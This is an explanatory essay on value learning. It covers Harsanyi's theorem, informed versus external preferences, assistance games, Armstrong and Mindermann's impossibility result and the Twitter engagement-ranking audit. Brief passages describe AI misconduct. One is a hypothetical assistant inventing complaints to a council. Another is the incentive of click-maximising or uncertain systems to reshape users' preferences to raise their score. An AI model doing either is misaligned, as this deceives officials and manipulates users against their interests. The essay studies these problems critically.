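# Whose preferences should an AI system count? Revealed, informed and external preferences in value learning

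## Revealed, informed, personal and external preferences

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as choices, ratings and statements, instead of working towards a fixed goal. Chatbot developers already do a version of this. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer the raters will pick. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. A system that serves more than one person also needs aggregation, which means combining people's preferences into one ranking or score it can act on.

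People want some things out of ignorance or anger, and they want good or bad things to happen to each other, so someone has to decide which preferences count. Economists, philosophers and lawyers were arguing about this long before chatbots existed.

### One vote, four motives

In a local referendum, a man votes to close the bar next door to his house. He may want to sleep. He may believe that bars bring burglars, which is false in this town. He may dislike the owner and hope to see him ruined. Or he may think drinking is wrong, and object to it even on nights when he is away.

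The vote looks the same in all four cases, and one tradition in economics would consider only the vote. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study purchases without making claims about what goes on in buyers' heads. A shopper who buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y has revealed a preference for x over y. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent, so if she later buys y, x must at that time cost more than she spends. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice in this way.

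In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), the economist John Harsanyi separates manifest from "true" preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, including those due to false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences, also called informed preferences, are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were calm. The man who fears burglars has a manifest preference for closing the bar. If he has no other complaint about it, he has no informed preference for closing it, because he wants a safe house.

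The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As summarised in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's entry *Preference*, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. External preferences can be kind, like the hope that a neighbour's child gets into a good school. Two less kind sorts, disapproval and antisocial preferences, often come up in arguments about which preferences to count. Disapproval is an objection to how others live because one thinks it wrong, apart from any effect on oneself. An antisocial preference comes from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

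| Why he votes to close the bar | Would facts and a calm mind change his vote? | Whose life is the preference about? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants quiet | Probably not | His own | Personal preference |
| He wrongly thinks bars bring burglars | Yes | His own | Personal preference resting on a false belief |
| He wants the owner ruined | Perhaps not | The owner's | External and antisocial |
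| He thinks drinking wrong | Perhaps not | The drinkers' | External: disapproval |

The two middle columns cover separate questions, namely how far to correct a person's preferences and which of them to count. If a town corrected every false belief among its voters, a well-informed man might still want the owner ruined. If it instead excluded every external preference, the mistake about burglars would remain, because the man who makes it is worried about his own house. A rule that removes some preferences before aggregation is a filter, and the political theorist Robert Goodin calls this laundering preferences.

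In practice, correction and filtering overlap somewhat. Disapproval of drinking may rest on a belief about what drinkers do to their families, and hatred of the owner may rest on a rumour. In such cases, better information would remove the external preference before any filtering, so a town that corrects preferences first may have fewer to filter.

A real voter would probably have several of these motives at once, which is a harder problem. The Penguin entry reports that critics doubt whether anyone can clearly separate personal from external preferences. Dworkin saw a related difficulty in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), where he describes the motives of people who object to the public display of pornography as a mixture of taste, hopes for their children, discomfort at their own interest and condemnation of the people who buy it. He did not think more research would separate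 these motives, because the words we have for motives, even our own, are too coarse. If he is right, an AI system cannot filter out disapproval just by asking people better questions.

### What Harsanyi's theorem settles, and what it leaves open

Suppose we knew everyone's preferences. How should we combine them? Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, on fairly weak assumptions, there is only one form the answer can take:

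W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is a number, called a utility, that measures how strongly person i prefers an outcome, wᵢ is the weight that person i receives, and W is the outcome's score for the group. The theorem (his "aggregation theorem") needs three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences over risky prospects satisfy expected utility theory. Roughly, the person can compare any two prospects, does not go round in circles, does not reverse a preference when the same chance of some third prospect is mixed into both sides, and treats no outcome as so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it.
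- The group's ranking satisfies the same conditions.
- The group's ranking respects the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher for the group. The theorem applies this to gambles as well as to certain outcomes, and in a slightly stronger form, on which it is enough that one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example of dividing fruit between two people to show why these conditions force us to add utilities. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. If Ann is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability a and otherwise a coconut, her utility for the apple is a. We find Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, in the same way.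 On the group's scale, two coconuts score 0 and two bananas score 1.

Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good and their expected scores must match:

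½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the joint outcome is worth the sum of the two separate ones. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group's ranking has to follow Ann's, so W(apple, coconut) equals a multiplied by a constant, which is Ann's weight. Bob's half is likewise s multiplied by his weight, so W = w₁a + w₂s.

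The three assumptions do not make the weights equal, so Harsanyi adds a fourth, that the ranking treats all individuals alike. There is also a long-running dispute about whether the result amounts to utilitarianism. *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)* (Weymark 2013) recounts Amartya Sen's 1976 objection that utilities built from gambles are not the right kind of number for comparing how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Sen is right that the theorem needs a further premise. Adding utilities is the same as adding well-being only if utility rises in proportion to well-being. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a combined utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten and another with none have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same.

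For value learning, the bigger gap is that the theorem does not specify what goes into uᵢ. It requires each person's preferences to be consistent, but consistent preferences can be spiteful or badly informed. The fruit version does tacitly assume that Bob, holding his coconut, does not mind whether Ann has a banana. If he envies her, the step that isolates Ann's share fails. The theorem still holds, because other proofs do not assume that people's outcomes can vary independently. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that these proofs use less intuitive algebra and that the resulting weights may not be unique.

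Harsanyi's formula can give different decisions depending on what uᵢ includes. Suppose a street has 100 residents, each with a weight of 1. If the bar stays open, 30 regulars gain 3 units each. Ten near neighbours lose 4 units each from lost sleep, 20 people lose 2 units each from a mistaken fear of burglars, and 40 people lose 1 unit each because they disapprove. The total is 90 − 40 − 40 − 40 = −30, so the bar closes. If the town only corrects the mistake about burglars, or only excludes the disapproval, the total is +10 and the bar stays open.

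Harsanyi used informed preferences and excluded antisocial ones. Dworkin excluded external preferences generally, even affectionate ones, arguing that counting them defeats the equal treatment that makes adding up preferences attractive. In their introduction, Sen and Williams mention an intermediate option of counting external preferences but giving them less weight than personal ones. They point out that anyone who does this no longer judges outcomes by welfare alone, and so is no longer a utilitarian in the strict sense.

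Harsanyi and Dworkin also use the word "personal" differently. Harsanyi contrasts personal preferences with moral ones, the impartial preferences a person has when he gives everyone's interests the same weight. Personal preferences in his sense are everyday preferences, including extra concern for family and friends. A father's wish that his daughter get a university place is personal for Harsanyi and external for Dworkin. So the uᵢ in Harsanyi's sum reflect many preferences that Dworkin would remove. From here on, "personal preference" has Dworkin's meaning.

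### What an AI system could follow

The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things designers could align an AI system with. Suppose the man next to the bar tells his AI assistant to get the bar shut down.

- Instructions: the assistant does literally what he tells it, and might flood the council with invented complaints.
- Expressed intentions: it does what he means, which presumably involves a lawful petition.
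- Revealed preferences: it goes by his behaviour, including the complaints he has filed and any evenings he has spent in the bar himself.
- Informed preferences, also called ideal preferences: it does what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. If burglars were his only worry, it would drop the campaign.
- Interests: it does what is good for him, objectively speaking. That might mean better windows, whether or not he asked for them.
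- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. The owner's livelihood and the drinkers' freedom now matter in their own right.

Gabriel sees advantages in revealed preferences. The data are available, and a system that has learned people's revealed preferences can act sensibly when nobody has time to give it instructions. He also notes the technical problem that many different goals fit the same observed behaviour. The vote against the bar, for example, fits several different goals.

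Gabriel's main objection to relying on preferences alone is that it is unclear why someone's wanting a thing should give an AI system authority to bring it about. People want things that harm them. They want to control how others live in private, and some want others to suffer. People who have had very little all their lives often learn to want little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would leave them deprived. Using informed preferences removes errors of fact and reasoning, but Gabriel agrees with David Hume that a logical and fully informed person can still want to injure himself or somebody else. So he prefers to align AI with values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

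I find the objection convincing as far as it goes, but it has a cost.

The drawback is that whoever writes the principles also decides which of people's wants to overrule. Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person can only be his own wants, and that even "he wants something bad for him" makes sense only as a claim about what he wants at a deeper level. On that view, a system that overrides a person's informed preferences to serve his interests replaces his judgement with its designers'. But Harsanyi's principle doesn't make the man's wants the test of what is good for the owner or the drinkers.

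Four questions are worth asking of any system that acts on people's preferences:

- What does it observe: choices, ratings, statements, or something else?
- What does it correct, and by what standard of being informed?
- Which preferences does it leave out, or count for less?
- Who decides the answers to the other three?

The referendum on the bar records how people vote but not why. It doesn't correct or exclude any preferences, so the fear of burglars and the wish to ruin the owner count exactly as much as the lost sleep. The people who put the bar's future to a vote made that choice.

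## Learning from clicks on a social media feed

A social media company has far more posts to show than anyone will read, so it usually ranks them by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post for two minutes or more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes this as optimising for revealed preferences, because the company takes engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

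Like the bar referendum, such a feed records what people do but not why. A woman who spends three minutes on a post insulting her party may enjoy a fight, may be checking whether the insult is true, or may be too angry to scroll on. The company logs three minutes in each case. To find out whether she wanted the post, it would have to infer that from her behavior, and AI researchers have a general theory of how to do so.

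### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing a system might do in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward function. In its probabilistic form, a program goes through four steps:

1. It starts with a range of reward functions the person might have.
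2. For each one, it works out how somebody pursuing it competently would act.
3. It compares those predictions with what the person did.
4. It raises the probability of the reward functions that predicted well and lowers the rest.

Usually many reward functions survive, and the early algorithms added a rule of thumb for picking one.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning will learn that coffee has a high reward, but it shouldn't want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting the person what she wants. The method also assumes that she acts as though nobody were learning from her. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would slow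 down, explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are.

Their alternative, now known as an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot. At the start, the person knows her reward function, while the robot has only a probability for each reward function she might have. In each round, both see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the same score, calculated from her reward function. Then the world changes and they play another round. Because they share a score, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to program teaching or learning as a goal.

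An example from the same paper shows how this changes behaviour. A woman can make two items of office supplies, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that took this choice as a plain display of her tastes would learn only that she prefers staples. If it began with no idea of her tastes, its average estimate of a paperclip's value would then be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

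Users of a feed do something similar when they scroll quickly past a post they would like to read so that they aren't shown many more like it. A ranking model that treats every action as a direct reflection of what a user likes will infer their preferences incorrectly.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, has built a general proposal for AI on this idea. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts choices, requests, commands, permissions and even inaction as behaviour. A company could therefore accept all three principles and still think clicks are a poor guide to users' preferences.

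Recent work has mostly tried to make these games computable. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings, compared with around ten or fewer in earlier studies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over time, these algorithms come close to 63% of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

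*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) repeats the criticism that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act in isolation, although a robot's own actions may affect what happens to them. It also notes that full planning in assistance games is still too slow to do during an interaction, and it gives exact solutions only for a class of problems in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Modelling the interaction corrects the mistake of treating people as isolated, but a program also needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. If that assumption is wrong, a faster algorithm will still reach the wrong answer.

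### How rational is the person clicking?

Most researchers allow for some error. In the usual model, the probability that someone chooses option a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β·u(a))

Here u(a) is how much she wants a, and β measures how reliably her choices follow her wants. When β is zero, she chooses at random. As β grows, she picks the option she wants most more often, and when β is negative, she tends to pick the one she wants least.

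Suppose a user sees posts A and B together many times and opens A rather than B 70% of the time. In this model the odds of A over B are exp(β·Δu), where Δu is how much more she wants A than B. The observed odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, so β·Δu ≈ ln(2.33) ≈ 0.85. At least three quite different people could have produced these clicks.

| β | Δu | Who she might be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Fairly rational, with a mild preference for A |
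| 0.1 | 8.5 | Careless, with a strong preference for A |
| −1 | −0.85 | Perverse: she prefers B and tends to choose against herself |

The difference matters when the choice of post also affects someone else. If showing the woman post A lowers another user's utility by 3 units, Harsanyi's sum (with equal weights) is about 2 units against A for the fairly rational woman, 5.5 in favour for the careless one, and nearly 4 against for the perverse one.

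Watching her choose among other posts would help a little. If β stays the same throughout, the company could learn that she prefers A to B twice as strongly as C to D. It could not learn the overall size of her preferences, because multiplying β by any nonzero number and dividing every utility by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. It could not even learn their direction, because that number can be −1.

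So the programmer has to choose β or make an assumption that determines it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in simulations where a robot learns from a demonstration and then acts alone. The robot did best with a middling value. It learned nothing from the demonstration when it was set to assume random behaviour. When it was set to assume perfect behaviour, the demonstrator could not show which reward function was hers, because many of them had the same best route.

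A middling β still treats errors as noise, which tends to cancel out over many choices, but people's mistakes often don't cancel out. If a user opens celebrity gossip every night and regrets it every time, the formula counts the repeated mistake as a strong preference for gossip. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well infer that the player wanted to lose. People don't make that inference because they know how hard chess is for humans, and Russell argues that the machine must also take into account how human minds work.

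### Why more data doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a program can't separate people's wants from their failings using behaviour alone, however much data it has.

They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. They generously assume that the program knows π perfectly, so it could not learn anything more by watching her for longer.

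Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π. With this planner, a woman's clicks are consistent with her loving political arguments, hating them, or caring only about gardening. Guessing cautiously doesn't remove the danger either. If every reward function is possible, then whatever policy the program follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

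A scientist would answer that silly theories always fit the data and that we should prefer simple ones. This is Occam's razor, and it usually rescues inference from results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three of the simplest pairs turn out to be useless. Applied to someone scrolling through a feed, they are roughly these:

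- She wants nothing at all, and her clicks are pure reflex.
- She wants exactly what she clicks on, at the moment she clicks on it, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she clicks on, and she is perfectly irrational.

All three pairs are short because any pair that fits her must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing more. A feed ranked by engagement comes close to adopting the second reading, which rules out the possibility that she would take back any of her clicks.

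Suppose a program did find the sensible account of her wants and biases. If we reverse all her wants and also reverse her planner, so that she pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, we get the same behaviour. Describing the two reversals takes only a few extra symbols, so the two accounts are about equally simple. The perverse woman in the table, with her β of −1, is a simple example.

The results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is very short. The further claim that the sensible account is more complex than the useless ones is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how messy real biases are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.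 A full account of a person would have to include such details. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed account is still about as simple as the sensible one, so we still could not use simplicity to determine whether she wants the posts or wants to be rid of them.

Beliefs cause the same problem as biases. In an appendix example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet when she could fold. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is better. The LessWrong post *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* makes the point that her action constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences, but neither one separately.

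People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and which aren't learned from observation. They think a few such assumptions plus a lot of data might be enough to infer what someone wants. Their result still undercuts the idea that a company stays neutral by going only on what users do, because the assumption that users want whatever they click is also normative and can't be confirmed from their clicks.

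### Potato chips, salad and one more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when a company wrongly makes that assumption. Their first example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills it may please her, or may make things worse if she wishes the bowl were across the room. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

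In their model a user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive: if a post appeals to it, she moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever system 1 isn't hooked. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of a post to system 2, while it is still interested.
- W is what she would get from doing something else in the time one post takes.
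- q is the probability, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains v − W per post, for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. In the second, it has had enough, but system 1 keeps her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more posts, each costing her W. Adding the phases gives her expected benefit and the expected length of the session:

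benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she stays away and both are zero. The company observes only the length. Take v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
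| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these feeds produce ten-post sessions, but one gives her twice the original benefit and the other gives her none, so the company can't tell from session length which it is running. When it can change only moreishness, as in the first four rows, making the feed more moreish lengthens her sessions for as long as she is willing to open it. Her sessions are therefore longest at the point where she gains nothing from them, and slightly beyond that point she quits. The company would see her engagement rise steadily until she deleted her account without warning.

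The company in this model wants to make its users happy, not to make a profit, so a charity that re-ranked people's feeds using the same data would make the same error. Moreishness isn't always bad, though. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider posts that become more valuable to system 2 as they become more moreish. If the value rises steeply enough, engagement and the user's benefit rise together up to a point, after which further engagement reduces her benefit.

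We can't learn from the model how often real feeds are in the bad region. Its most important premise, that system 2's preferences are the real ones, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It resembles the proposal to act on informed preferences, since it gives priority to the calmer self's preferences. Somebody could object that an evening of silly videos was a good evening, whatever the thoughtful self thinks the next day. The formulas would still describe the two selves correctly, but we would have to argue about which one the company should serve.

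### What Twitter users said about their feeds

For their audit of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, Milli and colleagues questioned users directly. In February 2023 they recruited Twitter users in the United States through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking had chosen for each person, while an overlay hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order.

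For each tweet, participants reported what the author seemed to feel, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The final data included 1,730 completed surveys from 806 people, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

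The next table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much participants varied on each outcome in the chronological feed).

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
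| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so revealed preference clearly favors it. When asked by the researchers, users judged it very slightly better overall but worse on politics. The researchers compared it with a feed of accounts people already follow, so the extra anger in the engagement-ranked feed wasn't simply a result of users having chosen to follow angry people.

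Milli and colleagues then tried an alternative ranking. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These selections had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

The details of that improvement are less encouraging. When the feed showed people what they said they wanted, partisanship fell almost entirely because they saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because they saw fewer attacks on their own side, while the share of tweets attacking their opponents stayed about the same.

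An earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found a different pattern for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, not just a reflex. If so, ranking posts by people's considered preferences won't eliminate it.

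The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis that drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had already selected half of them for engagement. Users might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the pool contained any. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

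The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it can't show lasting harm. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months. Those experiments couldn't detect whether ranking changes what people write. If angry posts reach more people, users may learn to write more of them, and the chronological feed would then contain more of them too.

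Ranking may also change what people want. Russell claims that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable in their clicking, and that this may be contributing to polarisation. A system rewarded for clicks does have an incentive to change its users, because doing so can get it more clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system uncertain about someone's reward function can have a similar incentive, even when it aims to satisfy her. If it can push her into behaving as though she had some easily satisfied goal, and it assigns even a small probability to that goal being what she wants, the push may raise its expected score. But neither the audit nor the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that feeds had changed what people want on any scale.

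### Are survey answers any truer than clicks?

One argument for learning from clicks is that they show what people like more accurately than surveys do, because people answer surveys according to how they would like to see themselves. For example, they may tell researchers they want thoughtful analysis and then watch funny dog videos.

This point has some merit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Their theorem also applies to answers as well as clicks, because a person's policy includes how she answers a questionnaire. For any set of answers and any set of wants, some planner would produce those answers from those wants.

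Users might also mislead the system on purpose. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people with different interests, and draw on voting theory to argue that people may have reason to mislead it about what they want. They then explore how far this incentive shrinks when misleading the robot means choosing something worse for oneself. Clicks are better evidence than survey answers in this respect because they are harder to fake. Ticking "no" on a survey takes almost no effort, whereas a user who fakes an interest in gardening has to spend time reading about it.

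But the reply shows only that survey answers need interpreting. Clicks do too, so it can't justify ranking by clicks alone. The audit also gives some reason to take the answers seriously, since random answers would not have slightly favoured Twitter's ranking overall and gone against it on politics. Embarrassment about a taste for political anger might explain that pattern, but the same people were willing to say yes to attacks on their opponents, which is odd if they were trying to look good. And if they secretly enjoyed the political tweets, it is odd that they mainly reported feeling angrier.

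Companies can also learn from whether people return to the app. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, so her visits are better evidence of her considered view than her scrolling to the fortieth post in a session. Milli and colleagues describe a recommender system, by Agarwal and colleagues, that uses return visits in this way. But return visits are a coarse signal. For example, the user in the table above keeps opening the app when her benefit has fallen from 5 to 1, and stops only when it would drop below zero.

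A company might do better to use clicks and users' answers together. In 2021, Milli and two colleagues proposed a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts what users say they value. Platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so the method is designed to work with a small number of answers. It still treats those answers as the standard, a choice that has to be justified on grounds other than the data.

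Neither kind of evidence shows why someone wants a hostile post. A man who says yes to a post attacking the other party may want to know what a politician did, which is a personal preference, or may enjoy seeing people he dislikes humiliated, which is an external one. The survey recorded a "yes" in both cases.

Milli and colleagues tested one way to reduce the hostility without knowing the motive. In a variant of their re-ranking, when a user had rated two tweets equally, the one without hostility towards the other side went first. This greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets compared with both original feeds, and it avoided showing people more of their own side. The designers' values affected only the order of tweets the user had rated equally, so someone who answered "yes" to the attacks and "no" to everything else would still have had the attacks at the top of his feed.

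## Drug addiction and what a person would want if informed

A feed ranked by engagement treats whatever a user keeps doing as what she wants. That assumption is even less reliable for drug addiction, because an addict may buy a drug every day for years while sincerely wishing he could stop. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi chose addiction as the test case for his own theory.

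By then he had renamed "true" preferences "informed" ones. His simplest example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B is useless, but Ron believes B is better and asks for it. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Giving him A respects his goal, since he asked for B only to get well.

### An addict who knows the facts

The addict is a harder case because he usually knows that the drug weakens his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family. He also enjoys the euphoria and knows that withdrawal will be miserable. There are real reasons on both sides, and Harsanyi thinks only the addict's own well-considered judgement can settle which reasons are stronger.

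If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he gives in nearly every time he feels the urge, though Harsanyi wants evidence that the decision is serious, such as a visit to a doctor for help. If another addict reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, that is his informed preference. The same goes for dying patients who depend on painkillers. Most will presumably want to keep taking them, but Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred torment to being unable to think clearly.

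Harsanyi argues that a person can prefer something he hardly ever does. His example is Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided to quit and has sought medical help but still smokes. Calling Jack's desire to smoke "stronger" could mean that he feels it more intensely, that he usually acts on it, or that he would rather satisfy it than his desire to quit. The desire to smoke may well be stronger in the first two senses, but only the third shows what he prefers, and in that sense his desire to quit is stronger. The choice models used for clicks measure how often people act on a desire, so they would classify Jack as preferring to smoke.

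Harsanyi also refuses to count two kinds of what he calls spurious preferences. One is compulsive behaviour, such as a neurotic washing his hands dozens of times a day. The other comes from self-deception, as when somebody persuades himself that he likes whatever is fashionable. Harsanyi admits that a disturbance can be hard to tell from an unusual taste, and suggests that the more pointless the behaviour looks, the more likely it is to be a disturbance.

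He doesn't put addiction on this list, although craving has a lot in common with compulsion. The omission matters because, if we treated every addict's wish for the drug as spurious, we would disregard the preference of an addict who had thought it over and chosen to continue.

### Why the addict's own judgement decides

In his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, Harsanyi uses "preference autonomy" to name his principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. The principle creates a difficulty, he argues, because any sensible ethical theory must distinguish rational wants from irrational ones. We don't have the same duty to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones.

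Other utilitarians can easily distinguish rational wants from irrational ones. A hedonist can call a want irrational if satisfying it wouldn't produce pleasure. G. E. Moore, who thought certain states of mind valuable in themselves, could call a want irrational if satisfying it wouldn't produce one of those states. Harsanyi rejects the hedonist's standard because people want real achievements and the happiness of others as well as pleasant feelings. He also rejects Moore's, since he can't see how anyone could prove that people ought to want only those states of mind.

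Harsanyi has to find the mistake within the person's own preferences, and he does so by distinguishing manifest preferences from true ones. For an addict, the most important requirement for a true preference is a calm mind, since craving gets in the way of choosing well even when the addict is fully informed. Harsanyi's later definition mentions only information and its full use, so the demand for a well-considered judgement has to exclude choices distorted by craving.

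Harsanyi denies that this brings in somebody else's standard, because the corrections change a person's beliefs and reasoning without giving him a new goal. He imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and picks history. An observer may say that Peter chose wrongly because he misjudged his abilities or job prospects, but not because mathematics is the nobler subject, if Peter has no wish to choose his career that way. Harsanyi thinks it would be morally unacceptable to make a competent adult live by our values, and he can hardly imagine an argument that our values are superior.

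This is convincing for Ron and Peter. But two of the addict's own wants conflict, and we still need a reason to side with the reflective one. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't favour either want in advance. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person vividly and repeatedly imagines the consequences of satisfying a desire and of not satisfying it, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Harsanyi objects that a craving might well survive this. He sees no reason why an addict who has decided he would be better off clean should let a procedure outside his rational control overrule that decision. But his reply assumes considered judgement should take priority over craving. Most addicts who seek help would agree, though their behaviour alone could not establish the assumption.

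### Can anyone be informed enough?

Several philosophers doubt that a fully informed version of a person makes sense at all. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To compare a life of drug use with a life in recovery, the addict's informed self would seem to need to know what each is like from the inside, and reading about recovery may not be enough. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of options, each of which causes trouble for the addict:

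- The informed self lives neither life. It may then lack knowledge that only experience can give.
- It lives one life after the other and remembers both. But a man who enters recovery already remembering how it turns out isn't living the life the actual addict would live.
- It lives each life and then forgets it. The man on the drug may then judge in favour of the drug and the man in recovery against it, and something has to reconcile them.

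Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises a similar ideal, which she describes as a bird's-eye point of view on all the lives we might lead. Such a view might also change what we care about. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that idealisation removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, an addict may care about recovery partly because he has one life and has already lost ten years of it, but a version of him that had experienced hundreds of lives might find ten years trivial.

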